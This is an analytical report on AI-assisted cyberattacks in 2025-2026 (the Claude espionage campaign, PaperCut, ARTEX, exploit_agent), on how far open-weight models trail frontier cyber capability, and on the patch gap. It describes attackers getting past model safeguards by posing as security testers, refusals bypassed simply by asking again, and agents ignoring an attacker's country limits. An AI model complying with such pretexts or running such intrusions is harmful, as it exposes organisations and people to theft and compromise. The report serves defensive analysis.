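In November 2025, Anthropic announced it had disrupted what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025), alleged Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to scout about 30 organisations, write exploits and extract data. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences, according to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation.

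That percentage, which comes from Anthropic, describes how the attackers divided the work, and the remaining 10 to 20 per cent may have included the most important decisions. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* says people still chose the objectives and supplied the access. The figure of 30 counts targets, not successful break-ins. The campaign is good evidence that a capable state group found it worthwhile to hand most of its work to a model, but it is much weaker evidence about damage.

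By the following spring, AI seemed to be helping attackers with zero-days as well. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first time the company had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have found it in time to prevent this.

#### PaperCut

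The best-documented attack came at the end of August 2026. On 27 August, PaperCut, which makes print management software, published a security advisory about two flaws. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI to work on them. GreyNoise, a security company whose sensors lure attackers onto machines it controls, had been tracking the attacker's server since July and reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

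The attacker started with an empty workspace at 14:44 on 31 August and used AI to develop exploits and test them on a practice network. Less than four hours later, the attacker broke into the first real organisation, in Australia. By 21:00 the attacker was a domain administrator there, with control over the organisation's network and user accounts. The next morning, hundreds of AI agents began working through a list of targets. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.

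GreyNoise eventually counted 440 compromised systems at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The agents harvested passwords or other credentials from 280 of these systems, but the attacker became domain administrator at only 12 organisations, about 3 per cent. The attacker left many of the other 383 alone for days after the first break-in, so they did not necessarily resist successfully. Where the agents reached domain administrator, they took 5 to 144 minutes.

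Still, ordinary defences made a difference. A commercial firewall blocked the attacker at one target, and one of the three routes to domain administrator worked only against organisations that had not patched flaws disclosed in 2021. Installing PaperCut's fix in the first few days would have protected every victim from the initial break-in.

A person was clearly in charge. At one point the system prompted the attacker for permission to continue, and the attacker caused the long pauses between break-ins and further action. However, the agents did not always follow the attacker's instructions to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil. Of the 440 compromised systems, 20 were in countries on that list.

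The campaign is better evidence that AI multiplies a practised attacker's output than that it turns beginners into experts. GreyNoise had already linked the same server to attacks on several other companies' products, and the list of countries to avoid dated from earlier campaigns. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation by Blackpoint Cyber, reached a similar view of what AI added. The techniques were familiar, but the attacker's system sorted failed attempts by cause, corrected its tools and tried again, which made it practical to attack hundreds of targets.

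The victims also fit Murphy and Stone's prediction that AI would expose organisations that had been safe because nobody bothered to attack them. Educational organisations owned 204 of the 440 systems, and charities, religious groups and libraries owned another 34. GreyNoise cautions that this mostly reflects who buys PaperCut. That is still consistent with the prediction, since an attacker who can break into hundreds of places with almost no extra effort has little reason to skip the poor ones.

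Nobody yet knows how much harm the campaign did. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access.

#### ARTEX and exploit_agent

The PaperCut attacker had to build much of the system, but others could download one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, describes a free tool that its developer released in July for authorised security tests. A user types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX splits the work among AI agents. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

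The FBI says criminals and other attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, manufacturers and others. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike thinks the person responsible was probably a 26-year-old in China who used ARTEX with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code (Phillips, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, 2026).

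The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. If so, attackers who use it need less skill and less time. The South Korean thefts show that an attack with the tool can do substantial damage, but it is unclear from CrowdStrike's description how skilled the suspect was.

Some of the larger figures reported for ARTEX are easy to misread. The FBI links the tool to a compromise of a cloud backup service that it says "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' accounts. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, this was the number of accounts the attackers tried to sign in to, not the number of confirmed breaches. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November, but some may belong to legitimate testers.

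The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and modified versions still circulate. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran it with cheap Chinese models, partly because those models showed no safeguards once the user described the work as a security test. The PaperCut attacker also used a DeepSeek model. The strongest test results come from a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release, but many of the attackers caught so far used cheaper models, which were good enough against poorly defended targets.

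Three days after the FBI's alert, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system with less human involvement. Google's researchers had found an unprotected server running software called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. The software looked for newly patched flaws in popular web applications, drafted exploits for them and launched the attacks without anyone approving each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026). Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole sequence. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator appeared from its records to be mainly interested in French websites.

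Exploit_agent's results are less clear. Google did not disclose the number of victims or name the operator, as NDTV noted in *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, and it did not establish that any of the stolen data was taken using an exploit the system wrote. A comment in one of the operator's files described the project as a pilot. Exploit_agent is the clearest case of autonomy among these attacks, but the evidence that it caused damage is among the weakest. In the PaperCut case, a person was in charge and there were hundreds of confirmed break-ins.

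A campaign investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows why an AI agent's autonomy should be assessed separately from the damage it causes. A Chinese-speaking attacker gave orders to an AI agent through the messaging app Telegram, and the agent found targets, collected tools and started attacks by itself. But the break-ins that Unit 42 could confirm had an effect were ones the attacker carried out by hand.

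### Has AI increased the harm?

Well-informed people have doubted that AI's help to attackers matters much yet. In March 2026, Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", as Hindustan Times recalled in *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Anthropic had disclosed the espionage campaign four months earlier, but the two accounts are compatible because one operation with about 30 targets would hardly show among all the break-ins of a year.

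Mandiant's judgement may still be right about 2025, but it is now out of date. By November 2026, Mandiant and Google were jointly reporting that attackers had let AI agents run whole stages of real break-ins. The PaperCut case also shows that AI-driven attacks work outside a laboratory, since they succeeded at 395 organisations within a few days.

Another doubt has held up much better. Practitioners point out that attackers using AI still mostly rely on stolen passwords or flaws that should already have been patched. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, still held this view in November. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, he says that attackers mostly aren't using groundbreaking methods and are going after known, unfixed problems "with much greater speed and scale". India's cyber-security agency, CERT-In,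 made the same observation about attacks on Indian organisations, where AI tools had cut the time between break-in and damage from days to a few hours.

This is a good reason to think that familiar precautions still work, but it is not a good objection to the dangerous window argument, which requires only that attacks become easier or more numerous before defenders adjust. An attacker who can quickly try a huge number of systems is a new problem even if he gets into only those that lack basic protections.

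After studying an AI-assisted campaign against a common type of firewall, the incident-response firm Arete concluded that AI improves efficiency at scale but does not replace technical skill. Unit 42's case supports this conclusion, but the overnight exploits at Anthropic and the FBI's description of ARTEX are evidence against it as a general rule. Judging by real attacks, Arete may well be right about difficult targets, but AI tools now supply the skill needed to attack easy ones.

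AI attackers also make mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Google says that current tools are fast but easier to detect, because they produce a lot of traffic and recognisable code. The models sometimes invent details and even targets. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems caught agents, probably run with ARTEX, searching for passwords to commercial AI services. The agents reported successes elsewhere that Amazon could not verify. Amazon sells cloud security, and its decoys could not show how many agents avoided them.

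These weaknesses give defenders some time, though perhaps not much. The FBI agrees that ARTEX is noisy but warns that its attacks can be over before anyone organises a response. Google predicts sophisticated attacks with no human involvement within three to six months and expects the tools to become stealthier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google sells defences against such attacks, and its prediction has yet to be tested.

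Some of AI's mistakes waste defenders' time as well. After two flaws in the programming language PHP became public in October, people posted hundreds of exploits that did not work, most of them probably written with AI. Security teams had to check them all in case one worked.

It is harder to tell whether AI has raised the total amount of harm, because that depends on what attackers would have done without it. Attackers had broken into organisations through PaperCut before and demanded ransoms, apparently without AI agents. Not every alarming attack in 2026 was an AI attack, either. In October, intruders tampered with refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, setting some to extreme temperatures and spoiling food. According to Eurasia Review, there is no public evidence that AI agents were involved.

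Counts of exploited flaws offer a rough check on whether AI has made attacks easier. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues found in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026) that attackers exploited 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, with no sign of an upward trend before 2026. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, Google counted an average of 11 a month in 2026, up from 8 a month in 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 132, well above the earlier record.

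That increase depends heavily on August, when Google counted 22 zero-days. If the average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly more than in 2025. Defenders may also have become better at noticing zero-days, and Google's figures do not show how many of the attackers used AI. Those figures would leave out most of the harm described above, since PaperCut and exploit_agent both relied on flaws that already had fixes.

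None of these figures measures total losses. GreyNoise counted compromised systems, the FBI counted people whose data attackers took, and Google counted flaws. The few dollar figures on record concern single incidents. In 2026, for example, Mandiant responded to several cases in which intruders ran up charges on a victim's account with an AI provider, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases $1 million in total. AI has clearly made some attacks faster and cheaper and has contributed to break-ins and thefts, but this doesn't establish that attackers are doing more damage overall than they would have without it.

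## How quickly attackers get what the best models can do

The access lag is the time a capability takes to get from a frontier model to attackers. It is the same interval as the preparation time in the three-date model, tA − t0.

### Routes out of the first developer

Rivals can reproduce a capability within months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By July, four publicly released closed models (models whose developers keep the parameters private) had done it too, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Rivals don't have to rediscover everything themselves. Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and a company can use distillation, which means training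 a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

A rival's closed model helps attackers only if its controls are weak. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, those controls largely stop mattering, and users can often reverse the training that makes the open-weight model refuse harmful requests.

Attackers may also get the first developer's own model. Thieves who stole its weights could run it without any monitoring. If the safeguards on a public model fail, as they did when hackers posing as security testers used Claude for espionage, attackers can use the model from the day of its release until the developer notices and shuts them out.

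Sometimes attackers don't need a new model, because better tools or a higher token limit can improve an old one's results. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that rated hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. Recent frontier models had taken 5.7 months to double the length of task they could manage, so the increase was equivalent to about ten months of progress. Some of it may have come from the second attempt rather than the higher limit.

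Further training can improve a released model too. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai says its open-weight model GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every improvement came from later training.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in 2023 why a capability that only one company can afford today will be within many people's reach later. Their model, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, relates an AI model's performance p to the money i that its developer spends on computing power for training:

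p = f_a(f_h(i))

f_h gives the number of calculations the money buys, and f_a gives the performance those calculations produce. Both improve over time, as chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. Training a model to classify images from a standard collection with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper each year, so more people can afford it (the access effect). They also increase the performance a given budget buys each year, so the biggest spenders move ahead (the performance effect).

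Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today and that the cost of reaching any given level of performance halves every year. A company with $12.5 million can afford the capability in three years, and a group with $100,000 can afford it in about ten. But after three years, the first developer can spend $100 million on training that would have cost $800 million at the start.

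The lead may be larger in practice, because the leading developers also increase their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect large developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. They allow for exceptions in specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

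The lead shrinks near a performance ceiling because the leader has little room left to improve, while the access effect continues to help everyone else.

The example also assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves. If somebody publishes a model with the capability in the second year, the group with $100,000 no longer has to wait ten years. It needs only enough money to run the model. The access lag can therefore be only months, even when training a frontier model costs far more than most attackers could raise.

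### When a stronger model can protect against a weaker one

The performance effect gives defenders some hope, since they may always have a better model than most attackers. The exception is where attack has too large an inherent advantage, as it may in parts of biology. In software, defenders can use the better model to find flaws before a weaker model does. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defenders' model finds 95 of them while the attackers' model finds 60. If the two search independently, the attackers can expect to find three flaws that the defenders missed. If the stronger model finds everything the weaker one can, the attackers find no flaws that the defenders missed.

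Pilz, Heim and Brown expect this advantage to be greatest against individuals with little computing power. A hostile state can train models much closer to the frontier. But even when the models are equally good, a defender with more computing power can run more copies and so search more programs or watch more networks.

A better model doesn't help defenders if nobody can act on what it finds. Defensive AI may need access to sensitive networks and permission to make decisions without waiting for a person, and both bring risks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the research group SaferAI says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. He was replying to the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which had used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's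 agents broke in. Open-weight models do help some defenders, then, but Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a typical hospital.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers can't easily observe when criminals get a capability, so they usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The basic method is to match an open-weight model with the closed model that scored about as well on the same tests, then count the months between their releases.

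In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones and on 70 narrow tasks, such as working out how an unfamiliar program operates. Each model had five attempts at each narrow task. The easiest of these tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest call for ten years in the field.

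A separate evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), combined results from several benchmarks into one scale by estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measures models with two indexes. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers general ability, and its Cyber ECI combines about 15 security benchmarks, most of which involve building exploits, according to jc-aiwiki (2026). *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry in October, compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on the cyber index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the lag in general ability of the best open-weight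 models since January.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
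| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best models since January 2026 | General ability (ECI) | 4 months on average |

AISI's headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyber tasks.

### Why the figures differ

The measured gap between two models depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On ExploitBench, which is built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, they scored 21 and 57 per cent. The two models would therefore look much closer on an index made up mostly of easy tests than on one made up mostly of hard exploit-writing tests.

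A single model's lag can differ from one measure to another, as it does for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, just over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average it reached step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On ExploitBench it produced no full exploits for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models averaged 20, so on that measure it had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap on exploits. That would make sense if the American models' safeguards had left rivals few successful exploits to copy.

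Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind on cyber than in general, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Epoch's comparison is inconclusive because its two figures cover different models and periods.

Epoch and AISI differ by more than their headline figures suggest. If Epoch counted from GLM-5.3's announcement on 14 August, its 6-to-7-month gap goes back to between mid-January and mid-February, around the release of Opus 4.6. But AISI and CAISI had already judged the older GLM-5.2 to be as good as Opus 4.6 on cyber. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 is much better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, so differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement.

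The figures are also less precise than they look. In May, Epoch AI gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its general index, which puts it about five months behind the best closed models. But the confidence interval ran from 148.4, which would put it more than eight months behind, to 159.3, which would put it level with them. Some errors probably affect every model's score in the same direction and would partly cancel out in a comparison, but a two-month difference between estimates still means little.

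### Why they don't show a trend

The cyber estimates are 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, 4 to 7 months in July 2026 and 6 to 7 months in October. They are weak evidence that the gap narrowed and then widened, because the October estimate comes from a different organisation, which used different tests and a different model. The two earlier estimates, both from AISI, are more comparable, but the second rests on only two models.

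The measured lag also depends on the date, and it is usually shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks when Z.ai released it, and if no better open-weight model had appeared, the lag would have been six months by the middle of August. Some releases also bring little progress. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, was only modestly better than the earlier DeepSeek V3.1 at cyber tasks. An average lag over a few months therefore depends heavily on which models come out in that period.

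An open-weight model can have a short lag and still score well below the current frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scores 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 matched that score, the best closed model had reached 60. The 3.4-month lag is how long ago closed models were at GLM-5.2's level, not how long open-weight models will take to reach 60.

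This matters most after a sudden jump in capability. AISI warned that its July estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into a harder simulated network every time they completed a run. The network had stronger protections than The Last Ones and no route that the testers had deliberately left open. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. Nobody can work out from GLM-5.2's scores how long an open-weight model will need to break into the harder network.

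Even if the number of months by which open-weight models trail the best models really falls, they might not get any closer in ability, because progress could speed up too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, a model eight months behind can handle tasks half as long as the best model can. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same would be true of a model only four months behind.

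### From equal scores to real attacks

Even if an open-weight model matches last winter's best closed model on a benchmark, several other factors affect whether attackers can do as much with it. Some of these factors help attackers.

The price of running a model is not much of an obstacle to attackers. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help if the model fails at random, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

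*DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Russian site the-geek.ru, describes a similar price difference in tests by the evaluation company Vals. An attack on a simulated company network cost $2 to $3 with an open-weight DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. The DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for Daybreak, an OpenAI model that only trusted partners can use.

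The hardware is more demanding. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Forkast, 2026), which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with high-end AI chips. Criminals can also rent servers, or pay a company that already hosts the model, but the provider may be able to monitor them and cut them off.

A model that does well on short tasks may still be bad at long attacks, as GLM-5.2's two results at AISI suggest. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that in one set of tests, GLM-5.2 often completed the scouting or an early stage of the break-in but never solved a whole challenge. Kimi K3 did better because it could keep track of passwords and systems through repeated setbacks, but it had no confirmed successes in Irregular's hardest set.

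Software built around a model, such as ARTEX, can supply some of the persistence the model lacks. AISI thought that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could also have improved the results on Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the same is true of open-weight models, testing one on its own understates what a well-equipped attacker could do with it.

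**Skill.** None of these estimates measures how much a model helps a human attacker, and AISI did not try to measure this in its Zero Energy tests. A practised criminal could take over at the step where an open-weight model gets stuck, while a beginner might not realise that it was stuck. The access lag could therefore be shorter for experts than for novices, even though both can download the same model at the same time.

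**Disabled safeguards.** AISI and CAISI usually switch off some of a closed model's safeguards to measure its full ability. The public version, with its safeguards on, is the more relevant comparison for most attackers. An open-weight model may be less able than a closed one but still more useful to a criminal because it refuses less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious questions but did not refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks.

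Some tests err in the opposite direction, making the lag look longer than it is. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals just by asking again, but CAISI did not test versions with the built-in refusals removed. A developer might also train an open-weight model to be bad at hacking before publishing it. Its scores would then suggest a long lag, which outsiders could shorten by retraining it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai took a different precaution, delaying the release of that model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, so attackers could not download it when it was announced.

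A model may do well on public benchmarks because it has seen similar problems, or even the answers, in training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's on standard benchmarks. But on CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. If something similar happens with cyber benchmarks, the real lag is longer than the published one.

Several of these problems could make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, while others could make them look less dangerous. But attackers don't need to match the frontier to do harm. The PaperCut and ARTEX attacks showed that the access lag is already over for poorly defended targets. Measurements of the lag in months matter more for harder targets, such as up-to-date browsers and well-protected networks, where only the best models have succeeded so far.

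## Why fixing software takes longer than finding its flaws

For some months, the access lag gives defenders better models than most attackers have. How much defenders achieve in that time depends on how quickly they can act on what the models find. Somebody has to check that a flaw is real, report it privately to the program's maintainers, write and test a fix, release it, and get it onto the machines that run the program. AI has made finding flaws much faster and cheaper, but the later steps still depend heavily on people.

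The fullest record of the gap between finding and fixing flaws comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give selected defenders access to its Mythos Preview model. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It has published counts for each step of the open-source work, which show where the flaws pile up.

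### Checking and reporting

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real flaws, but rated only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) high or critical. If the unchecked ones are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are real flaws that are high or critical.

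Checking a suspected flaw is slow because a reviewer has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, find out whether anybody has already fixed it and write a detailed report. Skipping this step only passes the work on to the maintainers, who already receive many poor AI-written reports. The group that develops the programming language PHP published 15 confirmed flaws between July and October 2026. It also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated others or could not be reproduced, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026).

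Even a confirmed flaw may matter less than the model's rating suggests. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. He also describes five flaws that Mythos reported in curl, a widely used program led by Daniel Stenberg. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five reports are too few to say much about the model's accuracy, but inflated ratings are a practical problem for maintainers, who rely on severity to decide what to fix first.

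By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it believed to be of high or critical severity, and another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting to be reported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs, and its policy is to send reports no faster than maintainers can absorb them. So even if Anthropic hired more reviewers, it could not simply report everything they confirmed.

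Anyone else who finds a flaw while it waits in a queue can exploit it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier review, VulnCheck described one that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. These flaws were fixed because the other finders were defenders.

### Writing the repair

Anthropic knew of patches for 75 of the 530 flaws, about 14 per cent. It gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some repairs. The reports were also adding work for people who already had too much.

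The first two reasons suggest that the figures should look better later. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard, which makes it possible to check.

| | 22 May 2026, flaws rated high or critical | 2 November 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
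| Known to be patched | 75 | 629 |

The columns cover different sets of flaws, so the rise from 75 patches to 629 is not an eightfold improvement. Both columns also include some reports of flaws that were not among those reviewed. Of the 5,087 reports in November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

A fairer comparison uses the May count of 1,596 reports across all severities, which Coopersmith (2026) gives in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. All of those reports were at least 90 days old by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for them, fewer than 40 per cent of the reports would have had a patch by November. The true share could be higher, because maintainers patch some flaws quietly and some of the reports were wrong. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the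 November totals fell from the month before because many reported flaws turned out to be duplicates. Still, the low number of patches is hard to explain mainly by how recent the reports are.

The backlog is also growing. When Garrity looked, the dashboard listed 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches. By November it listed about 11,800 more possible flaws but only 208 more patches. Many of the new candidates may not be real flaws, and the patch counts are uncertain too. Garrity found only 202 flaws marked as fixed in the accompanying ledger, less than half of the 421 patches on the dashboard.

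However, Anthropic says that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only completed repairs, it leaves out the flaws still waiting and mostly reflects those that were easiest to fix or that maintainers considered most urgent. For example, if maintainers fix two flaws in two weeks each and leave eight others open for months, the average for completed repairs is still two weeks.

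Repairs can go much faster when an organisation has paid staff and controls its own code. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning and repairing their own software, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview in a single release of Firefox, according to its *The zero-days are numbered*. Most were minor, and only three warranted their own entry in the public catalogue of flaws, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity*. Buntz also reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 31 a year earlier. Mozilla warns that other teams may have to put everything else aside to do the same, which a few volunteers working in the evenings usually cannot do.

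AI can find flaws and write patches for them. When Anthropic's tools produce a patch, Anthropic attaches it to the report as a suggestion. But someone who knows the program has to decide whether the patch fixes the underlying mistake and whether it will break other software that depends on the old behaviour.

### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its arrival on users' machines. For open-source software, it can begin before the repaired version is released. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public code before it ships them, describing them as ordinary improvements and leaving out details of the flaw. Anyone who can tell the security fixes from the other changes has a list of flaws that are still unpatched in users' browsers.

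*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that Epoch AI published at the end of October. The experiment tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could use the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to exploit flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet shipped. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day that version came out. They first told it to look for unshipped fixes, then let it work without help for up to 48 hours. Its task was to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page and send the file to the attacker.

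GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies that hosted the model blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

The $1,000 is the cost of one more exploit after the setup is done. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. An attacker might manage with less preparation, but the first exploit would probably still cost much more than later ones.

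The published fixes were also not enough to build the attacks on the most recent versions, which all needed a second flaw that nobody had made public. This makes the model look more capable, since it did more than read other people's fixes, but it also means that Mozilla could have stopped these attacks by closing either flaw. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October, so future attacks of this kind should be harder.

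Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on them too. They do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. They also do not claim to know how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. The experiment shows only that a freely available model could exploit the patch gap in one of the world's most carefully maintained programs.

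Software whose source code is secret has a patch gap too, though it starts only when the update ships. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes an earlier experiment in which Mythos Preview studied Microsoft's updates for the core of Windows. Without the source code, it identified 18 of 21 flaws in under six hours, for about $2,200. In the same study, it turned eight of 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits in about twelve hours. The first was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox shipped. In 2020, when people had to do this work, a Mandiant analysis found that attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

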